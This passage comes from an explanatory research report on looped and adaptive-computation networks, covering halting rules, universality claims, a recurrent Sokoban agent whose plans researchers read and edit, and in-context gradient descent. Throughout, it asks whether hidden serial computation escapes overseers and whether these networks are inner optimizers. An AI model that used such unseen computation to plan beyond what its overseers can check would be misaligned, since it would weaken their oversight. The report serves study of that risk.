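ACT gave little benefit when networks predicted characters in real text from Wikipedia, and the networks took few extra steps. They consistently used more computation at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps on random identification numbers, which more computation could not have helped them predict.

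Graves also set a hard limit on the number of steps per item, 100 in most experiments and 20 for addition. The trained networks used far fewer steps than this, and the limit mainly prevented very long runs early in training.

### The Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought ACT to the transformer. The Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking layers with separate weights, which makes it an early looped transformer. At each step, every position in the text attends to all the other positions it is allowed to see, then passes through the same small transition network. The model also adds a signal to each position's vector to encode the position and the current step number.

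Dehghani and colleagues note that with a fixed number of steps, the Universal Transformer is a standard transformer whose layers all share the same weights. Its recurrence runs through depth, revising all positions in parallel, whereas the recurrence in the networks Graves used runs along the text, one item after another.

In the version with halting, the model applies ACT to each position separately. When a position halts, the model copies its vector unchanged to the following steps, so the positions that are still running can attend to it. The model stops when all positions have halted or when it reaches its loop cap, a preset maximum number of steps.

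The clearest gains came on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks built from short artificial stories. For example, Mary takes an apple to the bathroom and drops it there, and the model must answer where the apple is. Each model was trained on all the tasks together, with 10,000 examples per task, and the figures here come from the best of ten runs. A standard transformer had an average error of 22.1% and failed 12 tasks, meaning its error on each was above 5%. The Universal Transformer failed none, with an average error of 0.47% using a fixed number of steps and 0.29% using learned halting. Most of the improvement came from the shared layer, and learned halting added a little.

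The number of steps rose with the number of facts the model had to combine. The average across positions was 2.3 steps for questions that needed one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. In the stories for three-fact questions, many positions stopped after one or two steps and only a few went on. These stories were longer and contained more irrelevant sentences, which the model apparently learned to pass over quickly.

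Halting helped more on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage and people can guess that word only if they have read the whole passage. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 7,321 | 0% |
| Universal Transformer, 6 steps | 319 | 17% |
| Universal Transformer, 8 steps | 202 | 18% |
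| Universal Transformer, 9 steps | 239 | 17% |
| Universal Transformer with halting | 142 | 19% |

The model with halting took 8.2 steps on average, so Dehghani and colleagues trained versions with eight and nine fixed steps to check that its advantage didn't come from extra steps alone. It outperformed both, and they suggest that halting acts as a regularizer, which discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The advantage is large in perplexity but only one percentage point in accuracy.

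Results on other tasks were mixed. In a test of whether a verb agrees with its subject, halting helped most when many misleading nouns stood between the two. With five such nouns, accuracy was 90.7% with halting, 89.2% without it and 88.3% for a standard transformer. Without halting, the Universal Transformer beat the standard one at English-to-German translation, scoring 28.9 BLEU against 28.0, but adding halting made translation slightly worse. Models trained to add numbers on sequences of 40 symbols were also tested on sequences of 400. The Universal Transformer got 34% of the characters right, against 7% for the standard transformer, but only 2% of whole answers, so a shared layer that can be repeated any number of times evidently does not guarantee that a model learns a procedure that works on longer inputs.

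### What the universality claim requires

The Universal Transformer is named for the claim by Dehghani and colleagues that "given sufficient memory the Universal Transformer is computationally universal". This means that models of this type can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealized computer with unlimited memory. A model type with this property, also called Turing completeness, could in principle run any algorithm, including any search.

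Their argument relies on an earlier network, the Neural GPU, which they take to be universal. The Universal Transformer becomes a Neural GPU if they replace the attention step with one that leaves its input unchanged, use a particular kind of transition network, and set the number of steps equal to the length of the input. A standard transformer of finite precision cannot be universal, because it takes the same number of sequential steps for every input. The Universal Transformer avoids this limit if its number of steps depends on the length of the input. In an appendix, Dehghani and colleagues say that this holds with or without learned halting, but that it does "assume a non-constant" number of steps, even if a formula fixes that number in advance.

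So the claim holds only if memory can grow as required and the number of steps can grow with the input. A trained model with a loop cap meets neither condition. If the cap is ten, the model can do no more sequential work than a ten-layer transformer, however long the text. Dehghani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that must process every element of its input in turn. A model with a fixed number of steps cannot compute this function when the input has more elements than the model has steps. They make this argument against the standard transformer, but it also applies to their own model once its steps are capped.

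Even without a cap, the memory assumption is hard to satisfy. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) points out that a Neural GPU's memory is proportional to the length of its input. Adding blank symbols to the input makes room, but nobody can say in advance how much room an arbitrary computation will need. The same problem affects an argument that reduces the Universal Transformer to a Neural GPU. Pérez and colleagues also proved that an ordinary transformer is Turing complete if its internal numbers can have unlimited precision and it can produce any number of outputs, but not if its precision is fixed. This does not contradict Dehghani and colleagues, who were comparing the ordinary and Universal Transformers at finite precision.

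Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object to this style of proof. Turing completeness requires one fixed system that handles inputs of every length. Many proofs instead use a larger context window or more precise numbers for longer inputs, so they describe a family of models, much as a circuit family has a separate circuit for each input length. Cui and colleagues include the Universal Transformer in this group and list it as needing unlimited precision, though they note that Dehghani and colleagues never state what precision they assume. Pérez and colleagues read the Dehghani paper as assuming fixed precision.

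Cui and colleagues show that when a deployed model has a fixed window, depth and precision, the computational power of the whole system depends on the software around it. If the software replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system can recognize only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, so it cannot verify additions of arbitrarily long numbers. If the software instead treats the text as a queue, it removes the first token at each step and adds the model's new token at the back. This keeps the text the same length and gives the system the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. Earlier work that Cui and colleagues cite shows that a similar system is Turing complete if it can add two tokens at a step, which lets the text grow. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers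 and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer of fixed precision cannot be Turing complete on its own.

A cap on loops prevents a looped model from being universal in the strict sense, but that does not make the model safe. A laptop is not strictly universal either, because its memory is finite. The argument from fixed compute depends on how many sequential steps a model can take before it must write a token, and a cap of ten thousand loops allows far more steps than a cap of ten.

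### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the repeated step from ACT and changed the meaning of the halting value. In PonderNet, the value λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n given that the network has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is therefore the chance of continuing through every earlier step, multiplied by λₙ:

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ₍n−1₎)

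With the halting values from the ACT example, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252, and at step 4 with probability 0.189. The remaining 0.189 is the probability that it continues past step 4, where ACT would always have stopped. When the network is in use, it makes a random draw at each step to decide whether to halt, and it outputs the answer it has when it halts. If there is a maximum number of steps, the network always halts when it reaches it.

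During training, PonderNet runs many steps and computes the loss that each step's answer would incur:

total loss = Σ pₙ × (loss of the answer at step n) + β × KL(p ‖ geometric prior)

The first term is the average loss, weighted by the probability of stopping at each step. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to pull the network's distribution over steps towards a geometric prior. β sets the strength of this pull. A geometric distribution results from stopping with the same probability λ_p at every step. If λ_p is 0.2, steps 1, 2 and 3 have prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the average number of steps is 1/0.2 = 5. The prior discourages very long runs but gives every number of steps some probability, so the network keeps trying different lengths.

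These changes address specific faults in ACT. ACT's ponder cost can be adjusted only through the remainder, which gives a biased gradient, while PonderNet can compute its expected number of steps exactly and follow the true gradient. PonderNet also averages the losses across steps, where ACT averages the outputs, and it returns the answer from a single step, so each step has to produce a usable answer by itself. This prevents a late step from dominating the result by making its vectors larger, which Graves observed in some ACT networks. The prior is also easier to set than τ, since 1/λ_p is just a guess at the average number of steps, and the guess can be rough. On parity, the only prior that prevented learning was λ_p = 0.9, which allows about one step on average, and a prior average of ten steps still led to networks that used about three.

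PonderNet is less flexible than ACT, whose modules can easily run one after another. Chaining PonderNet modules makes the training computation grow exponentially, because training has to consider every combination of stopping points. Banino and colleagues also suggest deciding when to halt for the whole input at once instead of separately at each position.

In a harder version of parity, Banino and colleagues trained networks on inputs with 1 to 48 nonzero values and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on the test inputs, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet also increased its computation from about three steps to about five, so both its learned procedure and its halting rule generalized beyond the training range.

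Five steps are too few to count as many as 96 values one at a time, so the network must handle many values in parallel at each step. This makes the result weak evidence about problems that do need long chains of steps. Both networks had a limit of 20 steps.

On bAbI, PonderNet used the same transformer architecture as the Universal Transformer and solved all 20 tasks with 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. The average error was 0.15% for PonderNet and 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, but the errors varied too much across runs to show which was more accurate.

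Later work also found that ACT struggles with longer problems. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a Universal Transformer with ACT on graph reachability, the task of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The model used barely more steps on problems that needed more depth than the training examples, and its accuracy fell to chance once the path was eight links long. The designers then dropped learned halting and set the number of steps from outside the model. Similarly, *LT2* (2026) describes how ACT would work in a looped transformer, but its models loop a fixed number of times during pre-training. The tests on Ouro, a looped model with an exit gate, address whether a learned exit works better in a large language model.

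### A halting rule in every layer

Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, returned to learned halting, with a separate halting rule in each layer. Their models are ordinary 12-layer transformers with about 200 million parameters, except that each layer can repeat up to 3, 5 or 7 times, depending on the version, before passing its result on. The halting probability depends on the current hidden state and on how close the layer is to its repeat limit.

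The design computes the probability of stopping at each repetition as PonderNet does, but the layer's output is a weighted average over all the repetitions, as in ACT. The average always includes every repetition up to the cap, so the halting rule as described determines how much each repetition counts and doesn't by itself save any computation. Frey and colleagues also set the ponder penalty to zero in most experiments. At the start of training, each repetition has almost no effect on the hidden state, so the model starts out close to a normal transformer and learns where repetition helps.

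They trained the models on 14 billion tokens of educational web text and compared them with two models that did not loop. The "base" model has the same number of layers as the looped models and about the same number of parameters. The other has 36 layers, so it uses as much computation as 12 layers run three times each. For mathematics they measured bits per byte, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability.

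| Model | Parameters | Mathematics, bits per byte | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 12 layers | 200 million | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| Up to 3 loops per layer | 200 million | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| Up to 5 loops per layer | 200 million | 1.737 | 50.3% |
| Up to 7 loops per layer | 200 million | 1.659 | 49.8% |
| 36 layers, no loops | 332 million | 1.801 | 52.3% |

Three loops improved the mathematics score by 22% over the base model and beat the 36-layer model. More loops added little. The 36-layer model did best on commonsense questions, which fits the idea that these depend on stored facts and that a model with more distinct weights can store more. Frey and colleagues then added memory banks, sets of learned vectors that layers can look up, which added about 10 million parameters. The best version reached 1.616 on mathematics and 51.1% on commonsense, where a 36-layer model with wider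 layers reached 53.5%.

The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reported that the looped model "scores 22 percent higher" at mathematics. That overstates the result, because the test measured how well the models predicted the given answers, not whether they could solve the problems themselves. Frey and colleagues say this limits what they can claim about reasoning, and that the findings may not hold for much larger models.

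No penalty discouraged the layers from looping. Graves had expected an unpenalized network to compute for as long as possible, but in these models the early layers hardly repeated at all, while the later ones repeated more. The increase began only once the model had become fairly good at predicting text, at about the same loss for all three caps. Training on next-token prediction alone was therefore enough to make a model use extra hidden steps when they were available.

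### Variable, unbounded and self-chosen steps

Papers on learned halting tend to conflate three properties of the number of steps: that it varies between inputs, that it has no upper limit, and that the model determines it. Dehghani and colleagues, for example, say they added halting in pursuit of a universal machine, but according to their appendix, universality does not depend on halting. Banino and colleagues write that PonderNet lets networks "ponder for an indefinite amount of time", but their parity experiments stopped at 20 steps and their bAbI experiments at 10.

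| Design | Varies between inputs | No upper limit | Set by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of a standard transformer | No | No | No |
| Universal Transformer, one step per input token | Yes | Yes, if inputs can grow | No |
| ACT with a loop cap | Yes | No | Yes, up to the cap |
| PonderNet with no maximum in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first premise, that one pass holds a bounded number of serial steps, fails only when the number of steps has no cap. With a cap, the bound is larger but still exists. Frey and colleagues' 12 layers, with up to seven loops each, can do at most as much sequential work as 84 layers, plus a little for the halting rules. PonderNet without a maximum has no such bound, although long runs may be very unlikely. If the halting probability at each step never falls below 0.05, the chance of going past 200 steps is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. But nothing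 in the design keeps the probability above 0.05 on an unfamiliar input.

A cap is also easier to change than a stack of layers. Dehghani and colleagues note that the number of steps can be changed after training because the steps share their weights. The bound on a looped model then depends on a setting in the software that runs it, so anyone relying on the first premise has to check that setting as well as the architecture. Raising the cap may not make the model more capable, as the graph-reachability result shows, but that has to be tested for each model.

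When a model sets its own number of steps, an overseer can learn little about the worst case from the average. Graves's networks settled at far fewer than 100 steps on the data he gave them, but the code allowed up to 100 on any other input. These steps produce no text, so they all count towards opaque serial depth. A developer can record how many steps a model takes on each token, but the count measures only how long the model computed.

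## A recurrent agent that learned to plan in Sokoban

A step count measures how long a network computed, but not what it computed. Researchers have worked out much of what one small recurrent network does during its steps. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

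### The network and its training

Planning programs usually combine a model of the game with a search procedure. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without either. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a stack of recurrent layers, each with a hidden state laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers examined, this state has 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates its state at a square by combining the current view of the board, the output of the layer below, and its own previous state at that square and its neighbours.

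A DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. Guez and colleagues call each run a tick. The best version overall, DRC(3,3), makes nine sequential layer updates per move. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the hidden state carries over from one move to the next.

The agent makes a fixed nine updates per move, so the first premise of the argument from fixed compute holds for each move. The second premise, that only text passes from one step to the next, has no equivalent here, because hidden computation can pass up to the top layer, return to the bottom and continue into the next move. Over 120 moves, the usual limit for an episode, it can form a chain of 1,080 updates, and an observer sees only the moves.

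Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

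Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and improve when given more time. DRC(3,3) did all three. When they tested it with seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve when made to wait.

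This is good evidence that the network uses extra steps productively, but behaviour alone can't settle whether the agent is an inner optimizer.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a safety research group, trained their own DRC(3,3) with only 1.29 million parameters for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Letting it wait six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and waiting longer than 16 steps slightly reduced the gain. The extra time mostly prevented hasty moves. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

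The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carried a 0.1-point penalty. Most of these cycles began in the first five moves, when mistakes do the most harm. The researchers think pacing gives the network more ticks to improve its plan, and several experiments support this. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced each cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving replaced many of their cycles with waiting.

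The network has no halting rule and runs a fixed number of ticks per move. Training on reward still produced a form of adaptive computation, because the agent could take a harmless step and keep computing. A cap on the computation per step therefore does not cap the computation behind a decision. However, the network may not represent these steps as stalling. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to tell from its hidden state whether it was in a cycle, they did little better than guessing.

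### Reading the planned paths

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on another DRC(3,3) to find out whether the hidden state contains a plan, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the network probably stores that fact in an easily readable form.

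For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. The main probes took as input only the 32 numbers for a single square, so they had little capacity to compute a route themselves. They still did far better than probes that read the board directly. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

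These routes changed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels the network marked a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks.

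In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hardest standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed moves and false predictions, was 86.4%.

### Editing the plan

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the hidden state. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. By default, the agent took the short route. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits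 with patterns from random probes of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

After a successful edit, the probes often showed a new plan along the long route, so the edit seems to have changed the plan as well as the next move.

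The results were weaker on ordinary hard levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the edit 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the second measure. The plan for the boxes seems to take priority and determine where the agent walks. When the researchers forced a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

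The network's plans and its use of extra time also developed together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from five extra steps.

### How the network builds a path

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traced how the network plans through its weights. Each of the three layers has a hidden state of 32 board-shaped maps, or channels, and the paper found that 59 of the 96 store planned paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels store moves due within about ten steps and others store later moves, so the network can plan to push two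 boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

To check this, they erased the state that selected channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

The network builds a path in several stages:

- Weights that read the board mark the squares beside boxes and targets as possible starts and ends of a path.
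- Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy these marks to neighbouring squares, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these values back along the path and erase it, so that another path can grow.
- Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the one with the strongest activation wins.

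In one large level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, since straight extension is stronger. It then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall to the junction and erased that branch. The path then grew in the weaker direction and eventually met the one growing from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network failed to backtrack and planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit on positions from 512 levels. It prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for the channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for those that hold near moves, where the network also uses negative values for other purposes.

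Serial depth is unusually easy to see in this network. Each layer update can extend a path by only about one square, so a long route needs many updates in sequence.

### Whether it is an inner optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that this agent is an inner optimizer that acts in an environment, and so that such optimizers exist. To count as an inner optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a system must search among options using an objective that it explicitly represents. The evidence for the search is strong. In a level with two equally good paths for a box, both paths are active at first, and one suppresses the other within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active.

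It is less clear how the network chooses between paths. Because the training reward penalizes every step, an agent that optimized it exactly would compare path lengths, but the path channels do not record length. The network usually picks a short path because that path connects a box to a target sooner, and the network then suppresses the alternatives. To separate speed from length, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path, whose activation was stronger on completion. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. Its criterion therefore differs from the reward, though the difference is harmless in ordinary play.

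The case against calling the network an optimizer comes partly from the same group. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the number of extra steps a level required did not track how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. The competing paths found in 2025 partly answer this objection, because they show that the network represents alternatives at the same time. But the paths compete locally, square by square, and the activation that represents a path also serves as its score. Researchers have not yet found anything in the network that computes values for complete plans and compares them.

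The answer therefore depends on what "explicitly represents" means. The network marks the targets, and positive activation spreads from them, which is the closest it comes to storing a goal. But its preference for short paths exists only in how fast paths grow. On a strict reading, the agent fits the search half of the definition much better than the objective half. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

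### Larger boards

The network solved some boards larger than those it was trained on, which suggests it learned more than a collection of responses to familiar positions. Its recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but its output stage cannot, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with simple probes and tested the network on levels from a public collection. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within the original size and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training boards.

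The agent still failed on some simple levels. It could solve a zig-zag corridor on boards up to 15 squares wide but not 16, however many extra steps it received. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that activation fades as a path gets longer, because the network had learned weights just strong enough for small boards. Multiplying its recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zig-zags up to 25 squares wide and a version of the backtracking level on a 40-by-40 board. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on that board got stuck in a loop.

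This gives some support to both sides of the argument about open-ended optimization. The network's planning was limited even with unlimited steps, but the limit came from the strength of a few weights, and the researchers raised that limit considerably without further training.

### Recurrence and reward

Planning did not require recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network that carried no state between moves and found a plan in its layers that also predicted box moves well in advance. But this network had to recompute the plan at every move, so the plan did not improve during the episode. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3), despite having more than twice as many parameters. DRC(1,1), which runs only one layer once per move, still improved its plans with extra steps and paced at the start of levels, although it planned less far ahead.

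*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared similar Sokoban agents at roughly equal computation per move. The recurrent agents did best with two to four layers, while those without recurrence benefited from more. The best recurrent design had four layers and outperformed the best non-recurrent design, which had eight. The results suggest that a shallow agent does less planning before its first move and catches up over the next few. Low depth per step is therefore weak evidence about how long a plan a recurrent system can build.

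All these agents learned from reward for solving puzzles, which directly favours planning, whereas a predictor learns from a different signal. Guez and colleagues also trained the same kinds of network to imitate an expert's moves, which is closer to prediction, and DRC(3,3) again generalized better than the smaller DRC(1,1). But they measured only how accurately the networks matched the expert, and the later studies looked for plans only in agents trained on reward. The Sokoban work therefore shows that a recurrent network can hold a plan in its state and revise it over many steps without writing anything down, but not that training such a network to predict text would produce a plan of this kind.

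## Looped networks trained only to predict: in-context learners and puzzle solvers

It is less obvious why a network trained only to give correct outputs would learn to search than why the Sokoban agent would. Researchers have looked for signs of search in looped networks that fit a formula to examples in a prompt and in others that fill in puzzle grids. Both kinds of network are trained to match correct answers and are never rewarded for the effects of their answers.

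### Gradient descent as a loop

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied it with regression problems in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*. Each prompt gives example inputs with their outputs, then a final input whose output is missing. In the basic version, an input is a list of 20 numbers, and the output is their sum after each is multiplied by its own hidden coefficient. Every prompt uses new random coefficients, so the model cannot memorize them in training and must infer them from up to 40 examples.

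The textbook method, least squares, finds the coefficients w with one formula, but the formula inverts a matrix, which transformers find hard to learn. Gradient descent on the squared error gets to the same place using only multiplication and addition, by repeatedly adjusting a first guess at w:

w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Here η is the step size. This descent happens inside the network as it runs and is separate from the gradient descent that trained it.

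von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can take such a step without storing w at all. For each example it keeps a residual rᵢ, the part of yᵢ that the current fit doesn't explain, and for the final input it keeps a running prediction p. One step updates both:

rⱼ ← rⱼ − η Σ rᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

p ← p + η Σ rᵢ (xᵢ·x_final)

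These sums have the form of attention, with the inputs as queries and keys and the residuals as values. The match is exact only for linear attention, which omits the softmax that usually makes the attention weights positive and sum to one.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and the step size η is 0.1. The residuals start at 2 and 4, and the prediction starts at 0. The first loop raises the prediction by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 3 and cuts the residuals to 1 and 2. Each loop halves the distance to the correct answer, 6, so the next two predictions are 4.5 and 5.25. A transformer that applies this layer ten times takes ten steps of gradient descent.

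### What the looped learners achieved

Yang and colleagues trained a single looped layer with ordinary attention and a feed-forward network, so the equations above describe something it could do and not necessarily what it does. If M is the layer, P the prompt and Y the hidden state, each loop computes

Y ← M(Y + P)

Adding the prompt back in at every loop was essential. Without this step, the error grew soon after the model passed the number of loops used in training. For the basic task, training used 20 loops and counted the error only over the last 15.

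The looped model had 0.79 million parameters, against 9.48 million for a standard 12-layer transformer. It matched the standard model's accuracy and came close to least squares. On a variant with only three nonzero coefficients out of 20, it beat the standard transformer, with an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples against 0.0017. Least squares had an error of about 10⁻¹³, so the looped model's answers were good approximations but never exact. The looped model saved parameters but not computation, since one looped layer needed about 20 loops to equal eight ordinary layers.

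Yang and colleagues also ran the models for more loops than in training. A model trained with 30 loops kept its answer steady past the thirtieth, while models trained with too few loops diverged. The stable models had usually settled on their answer before reaching the training limit, so the extra loops neither harmed nor improved it. An open-ended search would need extra loops to keep improving the answer.

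When the inputs were three times as large as in training, the looped model did worse than the standard one. Yang and colleagues conclude that it had not found an algorithm that works for any inputs. But gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same weakness. If the inputs in the worked example were 3 and 6, each loop would multiply the residuals by −3.5, so the prediction would overshoot the answer by more each time.

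### Evidence of an optimizer, and objections

The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues come closer to identifying the algorithm, because their networks are simple enough to compare weight by weight. They trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts and found that its weights, after rescaling, matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a network that performed equally well. On unfamiliar inputs, the trained layer degraded in the same way as gradient descent. When they applied the layer repeatedly with a smaller step size, its error also fell as gradient descent's did.

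A looped version trained to take two steps did better than two steps of plain gradient descent. Its behaviour matched that of a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up progress in directions where the plain method is slow. A theoretical result supports this. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a looped transformer trained on in-context linear regression performs one step of gradient descent per loop, with the steps rescaled to suit the spread of the inputs.

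Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term from Hubinger and colleagues, and say they arise "solely through the pressure to predict correctly". If so, training only to predict can produce an inner optimizer, at least on a task that calls for one.

Yang and colleagues object that the simplified networks in this work differ greatly from the transformers people use. Von Oswald and colleagues' results show some of that difference. The match with gradient descent was worse with ordinary attention and normalization. When each x and y came as separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only one step of gradient descent instead of two, apparently because it used the first layer to pair them up. Yang and colleagues also cite researchers who found that deeper transformers can carry out more advanced optimization methods, and others who explain in-context learning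 as a form of Bayesian estimation. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to cover only part of how language models learn from a prompt.

It is debatable whether even the simplest network meets the definition of an inner optimizer. It does move through a space of candidate coefficients towards ones that fit. But it computes only the residuals, never the squared error, and its objective is implicit in the update rule, similarly to the Sokoban network's preference for short paths. The squared error in linear regression also has a single minimum, so the network has no rival solutions to compare or dead ends to back out of.

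### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HRM, a looped network of 27 million parameters that learns hard puzzles from about a thousand examples of each type. The paper's Sudoku-Extreme puzzles have many dead ends, and a good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times per puzzle on average. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. The paper also uses ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids in which the solver sees two or three examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid.

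HRM consists of two four-layer transformers, each with its own hidden state. The low-level module updates its state twice, and then the high-level module updates once, using the result. Wang and colleagues call two such cycles a segment. At the end of each segment, HRM reads an answer for the whole grid from the high-level state. The next segment starts from the hidden states at the end of the previous one, and HRM can run up to 16 segments. Each segment has six module updates of four layers each, so a full run passes through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers in sequence.

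Training uses deep supervision, which compares the answer with the solution and adjusts the weights after every segment. The next segment starts from the previous segment's hidden states but treats them as constants, so no gradient flows back to earlier segments. Within a segment, only the last update of each module receives a gradient. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the states settle at a fixed point, which further updates leave unchanged.

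The halting rule comes from reinforcement learning. After each segment, the network estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the current answer is entirely correct and 0 otherwise, and the target for continuing is the higher of the two estimates after the next segment. HRM stops when the value of stopping is higher, or when it reaches the cap. Unlike Graves's ponder cost, this rule does not penalize extra segments. Wang and colleagues report that learned halting saves computation with little loss of accuracy, and that a model trained with a cap of 8 solves more Sudokus when they raise the cap to 16. However, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the code uses the halting rule only in training, to decide when to move on to another puzzle, and that the published benchmark scores come from running all 16 segments.

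### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced HRM to one network with two layers, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps the question x, a current answer y and a hidden state z:

- Six times in a row, it updates z from x, y and z.
- It then updates y from y and z.
- It does all of this three times before training checks the answer, and repeats the whole process up to 16 times.

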